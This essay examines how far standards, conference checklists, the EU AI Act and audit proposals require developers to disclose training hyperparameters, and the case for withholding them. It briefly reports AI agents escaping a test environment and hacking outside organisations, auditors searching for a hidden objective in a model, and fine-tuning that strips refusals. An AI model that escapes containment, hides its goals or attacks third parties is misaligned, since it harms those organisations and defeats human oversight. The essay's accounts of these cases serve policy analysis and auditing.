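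Many developers now write their cards from a template. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* describes its training section as "information to describe and replicate training", but the section's fields cover the training data, preprocessing, and "throughput, start/end time, checkpoint sizes", which aren't enough to replicate a training run. The template marks both the training procedure and the separate section for the model's objective as optional. In *Model card issue#1125* on GitHub, EziOzoani proposed adding a "training regime" entry to the annotated guide to match the underlying template file, but the current guide doesn't have one.

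Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a more general page of instructions, asks for somewhat more. It recommends that a card describe "the training params and experimental info", and allows a link to an experiment-tracking service instead. Such a link could be more useful than any field in the template, because these services usually log unsuccessful runs too. According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, however, developers can publish a model with no card at all.

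SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for machine-readable software inventories, has a dedicated field for hyperparameters in its AI profile, the part of the standard that covers AI systems. Each entry records "a hyperparameter used to build the AI model" as a name and a value, such as "epoch" and "100" in a sample record from SPDX AI. SPDX's *hyperparameter* page gives the learning rate, batch size and number of layers as examples.

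This format is a poor fit for a model trained in several stages. Olmo 3 has different learning rates for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but a name–value pair has no separate place for the stage. Developers could include the stage in the name, but they might word it differently, and software would then struggle to compare their records. The first conformance rule in SPDX's *AI* profile concerns licences, not training. These details come from version 3.0.1. SPDX (2026) published a release candidate for version 3.1 in January and warned that some features might change before the final release.

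#### Releasing the code

Two other standards cover hyperparameters through training code, which has to contain the settings or read them from somewhere. The Open Source AI Definition has the strongest wording of the six. It requires code that fully specifies "how the training was done", and its examples include "code used for training including arguments and settings used" and "hyperparameters search code".

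The examples, including the search code, apply only "if used". According to the SPDX page, developers often set hyperparameters by hand. A team that tuned its learning rate by trial and error has no search program to release, so it could meet the Definition without telling readers which values it tried. Even a released search program gives only the range of values searched, unless the developer also publishes the results.

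Volunteers tested the Definition on existing models while the Open Source Initiative was drafting it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The organisation stresses that these results were not certifications and that it won't review individual systems. It says leading AI developers have endorsed the Definition, but OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) states that the Definition "did not gain support", and prefers measures that assess a model component by component.

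One of those measures, the Model Openness Framework, divides releases into three classes. To qualify for a class, a developer must release all of its required components under an open licence. LF AI & Data published the stable version 1.0 as *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). According to White and colleagues, Class III, the lowest, requires the weights, architecture and basic documents, but its technical report need not be detailed enough to reproduce the model. Class II adds training code, and Class I adds the datasets, a detailed research paper, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. A presentation by Generative AI Commons, the group behind the framework, lists "Reproduction of a similar model" as a benefit of Class I only.

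White and colleagues write that the full training code, including code for "hyperparameter selection", SHOULD be open source. They use the capitalised words as internet standards do, so SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason and MUST does not. Code for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes under MUST. The framework is therefore stricter about post-training than about pretraining, the reverse of what one would expect from model cards, which give fewer numbers for post-training. Code for automated hyperparameter searches also comes under SHOULD, so a developer could probably reach Class II without any record of how it chose its settings.

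#### A conference checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. It introduced the checklist in 2021, taking ideas and some exact wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist and from model cards (NeurIPS, 2021). The current question on experimental settings is whether the paper specifies all the training and test details "necessary to understand the results", and the examples include "hyperparameters, how they were chosen, type of optimizer".

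Under the guidelines on the NeurIPS website, "information about how hyperparameters were selected should appear" in the paper or its supplement. The notes in the paper template omit this sentence. Another checklist question covers error bars and what kind of variation they capture, such as different random starting weights. The closest the checklist comes to covering rejected settings is a third question, on computing resources, which includes whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs.

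The table compares all six standards. "Not by name" means that a general requirement might cover the item.

| Standard | Final values | Ranges tried | Selection rule | Seeds | Code | Training stages | Binding? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card proposal | "Parameters", in one broad prompt | No | No | No | No | Not distinguished | No | No procedure |
| Hugging Face template | No field; separate instructions mention "training params" | No | No | No | Optional link | Not distinguished | No | No procedure |
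| NeurIPS checklist | Yes | Not by name | Yes | Not by name | Encouraged | All those in the experiments | Authors must answer, but may answer "no" | Reviewers may |
| Open Source AI Definition | Yes, with the code | Through search code, if used | Through search code, if used | Not by name | Yes | All | Only to meet the Definition | The Open Source Initiative does not review systems |
| Model Openness Framework | Through the code | Through search code, if used | SHOULD, with the code | Not by name | Yes, in Classes I and II | All; strictest for post-training | Only to claim a class | Developers classify themselves; others can file disputes |
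| SPDX AI profile | Yes, as name–value pairs | No | No | Not by name | No | Not distinguished | Only by choice or contract | Software can check the format, not the truth |

None of the six requires reporting every value tried and its result, and none names seeds in its rules on training settings. The Open Source AI Definition probably covers seeds anyway, since a seed would normally be among the "arguments and settings used". Governments can impose documentation duties that these bodies can't. The EU has done so, though the documentation is mostly for regulators.

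### How an author can answer yes and still leave gaps

Disclosing what is "necessary to understand the results" requires less detail than disclosing what is "necessary to repeat them". Krestnikov's paper includes a fairly conscientious completed checklist. The answer on experimental settings is yes, and it refers first to a section that gives the optimizer, a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a batch size of 32 and 5,000 steps, and mentions a linear warm-up followed by cosine decay.

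A reader can understand the experiment from that. Someone repeating it would also need the warm-up length and the optimizer's two averaging constants, which they would have to look for in the appendix or the public code. Krestnikov released the code. An author who hadn't could give the same answer about the same section, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the missing settings. The author might not even realise that any were missing, because the training software sets many of them by default.

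The phrase "how they were chosen" is also easy to satisfy. A sentence such as "we tuned the learning rate on held-out data" describes a method but omits the values tried, the number of runs and how much better the chosen value performed. Krestnikov's justification for answering yes lists settings and locations but doesn't mention how the settings were chosen.

The question about computing resources, which covers the execution time needed to reproduce each experiment, is a clearer example of an incomplete yes. Krestnikov answers yes, but explains that nobody recorded the time of each run for several groups of experiments, and that the 150 GPU-hours given for the original ones is an estimate. This is honest and arguably more useful than a bare no, but anyone who counted yes answers across many papers would count it as full disclosure.

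A separate NeurIPS question covers whether a paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results, but only "to the extent that it affects the main claims", which the author has to judge. For a new language model, the guidelines accept either a way to reproduce the model or a way for others to access it, so a company can offer access to the finished model without disclosing its training settings. On the question about code, NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer.

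NeurIPS enforces the presence of the checklist more firmly than its accuracy. It rejects papers without one before review. According to the website guidelines, reviewers will be asked to take the answers into account, but under the handbook from NeurIPS (2026), they should only "feel free to use" the checklist and don't have to read supplementary material, where authors are allowed to put the full details. The conference's code of ethics does list hyperparameters among the things to make accessible "to enable external scrutiny and auditing". Authors who violate the code can in principle lose their publication, but that seems unlikely to happen over a missing warm-up length.

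The website guidelines don't describe any audit of the answers' accuracy or give an error rate. A high share of yes answers would therefore be better evidence of what authors believe they disclosed than of what a replicator would find. An audit would be simple to design. Auditors could sample papers whose authors answered yes, try to fill in a configuration file for each using only the published material, and count the missing values.

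More specific questions would also help. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a 2021 conference on language processing, included the average runtime of each model, the exact software dependencies and the validation score (the score on data set aside for tuning) for each test result. A reviewer can check whether a paper reports these without deciding what is "necessary". ACL Rolling Review's checklist for papers in the same field draws on both the NeurIPS list and an earlier reproducibility checklist for language research.

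### Long lists that nobody reads

One objection to all of these standards is that few people read long lists of values. Most users of a model will never need to know its weight decay, and a card with forty such numbers might make them miss the two or three warnings that do concern them. There is some evidence that people notice documentation as a whole. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But downloads don't show which parts of a card people read, so this isn't evidence that they look for hyperparameters.

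The developer already has a configuration file and can publish it next to the weights instead of listing the hyperparameters in the card. Readers who want a summary can ignore the file, and those who want to repeat the run can load it directly, which is safer than copying numbers out of a table. Small projects can use existing tools, such as a Hugging Face training program that can upload a finished model and automatically add its hyperparameters to the card.

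A large developer would have somewhat more work to do. Its files may refer to private datasets or internal software, and someone would have to remove those references without making the rest unusable. That is still a small job compared with training the model, and adding the files and scores of the rejected runs would take little more work if the team saved them. The serious drawbacks, if there are any, come from what competitors or malicious users could do with the values.

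## The case for disclosure to regulators and auditors in confidence

A developer worried about its competitors can still show its settings to people who don't compete with it. Supporters of confidential disclosure want developers to publish an account of a model's training stages and what each one optimised. The detailed hyperparameters would go to regulators and auditors, who have the expertise to use them and a duty to keep them secret.

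Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest argument for confidential disclosure. They think many safety-relevant details are "legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation", so publishing more would not by itself let outsiders judge whether to trust the strongest models. They want independent auditors to see non-public material such as training processes, model internals and records of how a company divides its computing power. The auditors' full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Companies already share sensitive information on similar terms with financial auditors and prospective buyers.

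The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. For now, an auditor who receives a list of hyperparameters would largely have to trust that it is accurate.

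### What an auditor could do with the settings

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a model and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and fine-tune the weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, documentation, data and hyperparameters.

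Advocates of confidential disclosure argue that sharing hyperparameters saves auditors time. Auditors sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether it still has dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. Developers often spend weeks or months finding fine-tuning settings that work, and an auditor who starts from those settings doesn't have to repeat the search. The results are probably more reliable too. A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high damages its abilities, so in either case the auditor could wrongly conclude that a dangerous ability isn't there.

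But an auditor can run this test with any fine-tuning settings that work, without knowing the KL coefficient from the original reinforcement learning run or the learning rates that the developer tried and rejected. The argument for disclosing those is that they can help auditors decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that knowing a developer's methods can reveal shortcuts and help auditors trace a fault to the decision behind it. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers were unrepresentative, an auditor would know which social biases to look for. A low KL coefficient could be a reason to test for flattery. The paper cites dataset audits that found hateful and abusive material in widely used training data, but its discussion of outside-the-box access gives no comparable example of an auditor finding a problem through a hyperparameter.

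There is also a good argument for starting from the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves. A developer's documentation can be mistaken or out of date.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what different kinds of access are worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the target model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The value of access depended on the task:

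- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did.
- To detect whether a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different input, deeper access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, it was crucial to see one layer of the model's internal activity. Seeing further layers mattered much less.

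Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to documentation or logs, though they suggest it as an extension. Their finding that access can have diminishing returns may therefore not apply to hyperparameters. They also describe an earlier exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. That is good evidence for giving auditors more than black-box access, but it supports disclosing weights and data more directly than disclosing a learning rate.

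### Keeping the settings secret

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to prevent leaks. A developer can let auditors run tests remotely while the weights stay on its own servers. It can host the auditors on site in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It can also use legal safeguards, such as non-disclosure agreements and rules against conflicts of interest.

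The technical and physical measures protect weights better than they protect hyperparameters. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, and an inspector can't carry them out unnoticed. A learning rate is one number that anyone who sees it can remember. Law and contract would therefore have to provide most of the protection for hyperparameters.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations over "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company. According to its sources, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that these evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another lab at the same time. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit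 them. That seems right, but auditors would still add to the risk.

Outside evaluators currently get little access to frontier models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they receive "limited (often unverifiable) information about models" and have only days to do their work. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A table of hyperparameters would have been of little use to them under those conditions.

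### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law requires a version of confidential disclosure. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that the provider of a general-purpose AI model must prepare. It covers training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is "designed to optimise for" and, in the same clause, "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". It also covers computing resources, training time and "other relevant details related to the training". For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, the provider must also describe in detail any measures for adapting the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning".

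"Designed to optimise for" fairly clearly refers to a model's training objective, but "parameters" is much less clear and could be read in at least three ways.

The same annex requires providers to state the "number of parameters", where "parameters" can only mean weights, but nobody could describe the relevance of billions of individual weights.

**Hyperparameters.** This reading suits the context, because the phrase comes straight after the objective in a passage about the training process.

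The phrase in Annex XI may refer to the factors that influence a decision. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which covers high-risk AI systems, uses almost the same phrase shortly after "the main classification choices". In a credit-scoring system, for example, an inspector might want to know how much income counts compared with age. EU platform law uses "main parameters" in a similar sense, for the factors that decide how a website ranks results. The phrase in Annex XI may simply come from Annex IV.

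The Act's exemption for open-source models refers to a model's "parameters, including the weights", which suggests that parameters include more than weights but doesn't specify what else. Neither annex defines the term. For a language model, "hyperparameters" is the most sensible reading, but a provider could defend another.

Even if the annex is read as covering hyperparameters, it requires a description of their relevance and doesn't mention their values. A provider could describe the relevance of the KL coefficient by saying that it limits how far the model moves from its starting point, which an auditor could find in a textbook.

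In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) present documentation templates for the Act that cover hyperparameters and are aimed mainly at the Annex IV requirements. They interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, and two didn't see why hyperparameters needed documenting. The team replied that inspecting them can show how biased a model might be. In its example, a developer tunes a loan-approval model only for predictive performance, without measuring fairness, and the model then approves too few applicants from marginalised groups. The example is a better argument for disclosing the selection rule than the hyperparameters themselves, because an inspector who saw only the final learning rate couldn't tell what criterion the developer had used to choose it.

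Other participants asked how to avoid giving away trade secrets. Lucaj and colleagues told them they could describe a model's type and architecture without disclosing "business-critical information, such as fine-tuning strategies or optimization methods". This weakens the template, since many hyperparameters are details of fine-tuning or optimization.

### The Model Documentation Form

The main official guide to these duties is a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission endorsed. Its transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, July 2025), includes a Model Documentation Form that providers can fill in to comply. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed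 only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

The form's main field on training covers the stages, methods, design choices and objective, along with "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable". In the field's 78-word sample answer, an imaginary provider starts from random weights and uses the Adam optimizer. It pretrains the model for one epoch to predict the next word, using the cross-entropy loss, then post-trains it on human preferences for ten epochs "to align the model with human values" and make it more useful.

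The sample contains no learning rate, batch size, schedule, weight decay or penalty weight. Its description of post-training doesn't identify the objective either. A dataset of human preferences can be used for DPO or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, and the goal of aligning a model with human values doesn't specify a loss function. Ten epochs would also raise questions, since reward models are usually trained for one. An expert would want to know the learning rate to judge whether ten was excessive, because many passes at a very low rate can change a model less than one pass at a high rate.

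The field has room for training hyperparameters. Its recommended length is 400 words, about five times the length of the sample, and Olmo 3's peak learning rate, warm-up, decay, batch size and token count would fit in about 30 words. But companies tend to copy the level of detail in an official example, and the sample gives them no reason to include such values.

Another field, with a recommended length of 200 words, covers how and why the provider made its key design choices. This is the closest the form comes to covering the selection rule. A provider could use it to list the values it tried, or could write only that it chose Adam because Adam is widely used.

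The table shows which recipients the form specifies for the items most relevant to training.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages, objective and "relevance of different parameters" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
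| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of hardware use | A range | No |
| Learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient | No specific field | No specific field | No specific field |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could use the numerical fields to check the written description. Training an ordinary dense model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The form's sample figures are 73 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens of data and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. They come from separate fields and aren't supposed to match, but if they described one model, the computation would be enough for about 55 trillion tokens, or 3.7 passes through the data. On a real form, that would be hard to reconcile with a claim of one epoch of pretraining unless post-training had used most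 of the computation. A national authority could make only a rough check, because it would receive only an order of magnitude for the computation.

#### What changed between drafts

Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced the form in March 2025 and gave the relevance of different parameters its own field. That field only repeated the wording of Annex XI, with no explanation, sample answer or recommended length. A separate field for the general description of training had a recommended length of 200 words and the same sample answer as in the final version.

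The final version merged the two fields and doubled the recommended length. Its introductory note doesn't give a reason. Perhaps providers had complained that they didn't know what to write in the separate field, and merging it avoided defining "parameters". Merging the fields made omissions harder to see. A regulator would have noticed an empty box, but in the merged field a provider can leave out the relevance of parameters and still appear to have answered in full, as in the sample.

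The March draft also had a section for models with systemic risk, which included a field for a detailed description of alignment and fine-tuning. The final code covers those duties in its safety and security chapter instead, so for the most capable models, the AI Office may be able to get a fuller account of post-training than the form provides.

### Requests, secrecy and exemptions

Under the code, providers should give companies that build on a model the information meant for them without being asked, but regulators must request theirs. The AI Office must specify the items it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary for its tasks. National authorities must make their requests through the Office. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives the information to protect trade secrets and keep the data secure.

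The AI Office can request more than the form covers. Signatories also agree to provide "any additional information" that the Office needs for its tasks, which could include a configuration file. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself in some circumstances and request access through technical means, including source code. The Office can therefore request detailed hyperparameters, but it has to know that it wants them and be able to justify the request.

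Companies that build products on a model can also request further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own legal duties. Signatories should normally provide it within 14 days. A company whose fine-tuning kept failing might have a case for seeing the original settings, but most companies wouldn't.

Open-source models are largely exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a provider has to release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, but not its training settings. The public loses nothing from the exemption in Olmo 3's case, because Ai2 publishes those settings anyway. But another developer could release the weights of a medium-sized model without disclosing how it trained them, and it wouldn't have to prepare this documentation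 for the AI Office either.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The first reported information requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests addressed issues "such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

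Virkkunen's list does not include training settings. The list was only a set of examples, so the questions may still cover them, but the incidents had more to do with containment than with learning rates. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in December that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

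*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. The outcome could indirectly affect access to training records. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the Commission or a court reads that exclusion broadly, a developer might argue that its rejected training runs are also research and that it doesn't have to disclose them. An auditor would need those runs to check the selection rule.

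### Recording the settings as training happens

Under the code, signatories keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after a model goes on the market. (The March draft said ten years after its withdrawal.) This applies only to what is in the documentation, so if a provider leaves the learning rate out of the form, nothing in the transparency chapter specifically requires it to keep a record of that value.

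Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a more durable record in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Developers would log events as they happen, from the choice of data to deployment, and record the name of whoever approved each step. For pretraining, the log would include a "training configuration sufficient to reproduce the run". The team also wrote a small open-source program that developers can attach to a Hugging Face training script to record the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, seed, and results such as the loss.

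The log uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data, to make later changes detectable. The program computes each entry's hash from that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes the learning rate in entry 40 from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the stored hash no longer matches the entry, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. The developer could hide the change by recalculating every hash from entry 40 onwards, so someone outside the company needs to hold a recent hash for comparison. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services for this.

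The same technique allows a compromise between publication and secrecy. A developer could publish the hash of its configuration file on the day it releases a model, and show the file only to the AI Office. If a dispute arose two years later, the Office could confirm that it had the original file, and competitors would have learned nothing useful. (The file would need to contain some random text, or a competitor could guess likely settings and check whether their hash matched.)

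An audit trail also documents the selection rule more fully than the form does. If the log records every run at launch, it includes those the developer later rejected, and removing one breaks the chain. But the log can't reveal a run that nobody recorded or prove that the software used the logged values. Both require technical verification of the run itself. The team also acknowledges that a trail provides traceability but "not causal explanation". An investigator might find that a developer had halved the KL coefficient shortly before users began to complain about flattery. To show that the change caused the flattery, someone would have to retrain the model with the old value.

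### What an authority could conclude

Suppose two developers train the same model on the same preference data, which slightly overrates flattery. One uses a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.1. As the earlier calculation showed, the lower β could make flattering answers far more common. Both developers could truthfully submit the sample answer from the Model Documentation Form word for word, so an authority that had only the form could not tell the two models apart.

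With both configuration files, the authority would see how the settings differ and know which model to worry about. It would still have to test both models to measure how often they flatter users, but the settings would help it explain why the results differed.

The case for confidential disclosure is much stronger for auditors who can both test the model and read its settings than for an office that only receives forms. It also depends on the auditors' expertise. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill. They also recommend a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

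### What the public can learn

The EU's arrangements don't give the public the account of training stages and objectives that supporters of confidential disclosure promise. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation, and the public summary that the Act requires is about training content. A competitor would gain nothing from a paragraph like the form's sample answer, but real answers of that kind are confidential by default. The Commission could fix this without exposing trade secrets by asking providers to publish these answers, or short versions of them.

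Audit reports could tell the public more, but developers want some control over what they contain. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Another source said that information labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Hyperparameters could easily fall into both categories.

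An auditor could still publish a lot without revealing any hyperparameter values. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods. A report could state that the auditor had read the configuration files for every post-training run, including the rejected ones, and that the improvement claimed in the system card was larger than the variation between seeds. That would be far more informative than the training section of any current system card for a closed model. But readers would have to trust the auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers.

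## The case for withholding hyperparameters

The best-known case for withholding training details is one sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it gave no hyperparameters. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding further details of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, "training method, or similar".

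### OpenAI's reasons in 2023 and since

The report gives competition and safety equal weight, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did not. In an interview for Kahn's Fortune article on the release of GPT-4 (2023), he said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy GPT-4 quickly. Safety would become a reason to limit information later, when models could easily do serious harm. He took the same line in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from the following month. AI was still "in the competitive phase", he said, but "there will come a day" when safety would be the obvious reason not to open-source a model. (He was discussing the release of whole models, which gives away far more than a table of hyperparameters.)

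By Sutskever's account, the safety reason was mostly a prediction about future models. Models have since become much more capable, so OpenAI could make a stronger safety argument now. The training section of its GPT-6 Astra system card gives no reason for omitting the settings, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI has changed its mind, since a company needn't defend a settled policy in every document.

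There is better evidence that competition still matters to developers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worried that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised a similar objection to a draft federal bill. The group's policy director told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the audits and data-sharing in the draft "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets".

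OpenAI also planned some further disclosure in 2023. In the paragraph after the famous sentence, it wrote that it would give more technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This plan is close to confidential disclosure, although OpenAI would have chosen the recipients.

### Trade secrets

Developers find good hyperparameters largely by paying for training runs that they then discard. OpenAI wrote that for very large runs like GPT-4, "it is not feasible to do extensive model-specific tuning", so it developed methods that behave predictably at different scales to learn from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

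A hyperparameter search can be expensive even when each run is small. If each trial uses a thousandth of the final run's computation, 200 trials use a fifth as much as the final run. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025) puts the cost of building GPT-4 at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a search on that scale could cost tens of millions. A competitor that read the results in a model card would save part of that money and probably some months of work.

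Cost alone doesn't make something a trade secret, though. Broadly, American law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Three of the papers discussed earlier used the same learning rate for reinforcement learning, 10⁻⁶, so a developer that spent a million dollars arriving at that value would have nothing worth hiding.

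A developer's rules for adjusting hyperparameters as a model grows, and its records of what failed, are probably worth much more than any final value. A rival with those records could avoid the same failures. The trade-secret argument is therefore strongest against publishing the rule for selecting hyperparameters, which is also what readers most need to judge how much of a result is luck.

One reply is that the secrets soon lose their value. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and it could publish each model's settings when it retires that model. But OpenAI seems likely to reuse much of each recipe in the next model, since its description of reinforcement learning covers its reasoning models as a group. Waiting two or three generations to publish would solve most of this problem and still let researchers check old claims, but it would be too slow for anyone deciding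 whether to trust a model now on sale.

### Helping rivals and malicious users

The competitive and safety reasons overlap if some rivals are careless. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that other developers would leave out some of the safety limits that OpenAI imposes. If a careless developer could copy a careful one's recipe, it would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the careful developer would be under more pressure to cut its own testing short. David Robusto, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation, also thinks the competitive worry is real. He told Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* that competitors can pick up "any sort of inch" that a company gives. (He mentioned a duller reason too, which is that thorough documentation takes a lot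 of time.)

But rivals can already get good recipes elsewhere. Ai2 has published settings for every stage of Olmo 3, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3 has disclosed how many specialist models it used, and DAPO published a full reinforcement learning recipe in 2025. A closed developer's hyperparameters would help a rival only to the extent that they improve on these. The improvement might be small for supervised fine-tuning but large for reinforcement learning at the frontier, where public recipes mostly come from smaller runs.

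Some developers publish their hyperparameters, but this doesn't prove that others would lose little by doing the same. Ai2 wants other people to build on its work. A company that sells access to the best available model has more to lose, and its customers don't need the hyperparameters.

Another difficulty with the argument from misuse is that hyperparameters are a small part of what a malicious group would lack. California's law on frontier models, discussed below, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A group with that much money could probably hire people who know how to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The argument therefore applies more strongly to governments and wealthy companies than to terrorists.

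People with little money are more likely to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to remove its refusals than to pretrain their own. They need fine-tuning settings for that model, which researchers already publish in quantity, and have no use for the batch size of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining run. A new technique that let a small team cheaply add a dangerous skill to a downloaded model would be an exception. A developer that discovered one would have a good reason to withhold the technique and its settings, but that reason wouldn't apply to the rest of the training recipe.

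Secrecy may also reduce safety. According to a 2023 article from The Verge excerpted on downes.ca, some critics thought OpenAI's silence made it harder to develop safeguards against the threats posed by systems like GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies that call such details proprietary or dangerous to share also openly acknowledge that their models carry enormous risks, which is a reason for outsiders to want more information. This doesn't refute the argument from misuse, since both dangers could be real, but a developer that relies on that argument ought to explain why publishing is more dangerous than secrecy.

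### Settings that work for only one model

Withholding hyperparameters would do less harm if they were of little use outside the run they came from, and this is partly true. Olmo 3's learning rates, for example, suit its batch sizes and the way its software packs examples together, so someone who copied one into another project might get worse results than by guessing.

The argument that hyperparameters are uninformative to readers is hard to reconcile with the one from trade secrecy, because rivals would gain nothing from uninformative values. A developer could reply that the values are useful only to those with very similar architecture, data and hardware, who are mostly its closest competitors. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't justify withholding the values from auditors, who examine the same model that the settings produced and don't need them to apply to another one.

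OpenAI's own work also counts against the strong version of the argument. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here C is the computation used in training, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using partial results, and the prediction was very close. This would hardly have worked if the right settings for a large model had no predictable relation to those for small ones. Rules for adjusting hyperparameters can apparently transfer between model sizes, even if individual values do not. Readers would therefore learn much more from values for several model sizes than from values for one.

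Many readers don't want to copy the settings anyway. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates flattery, a critic wants the KL coefficient to understand how one particular model turned out, whether or not the same coefficient would suit another.

### Testing the finished model

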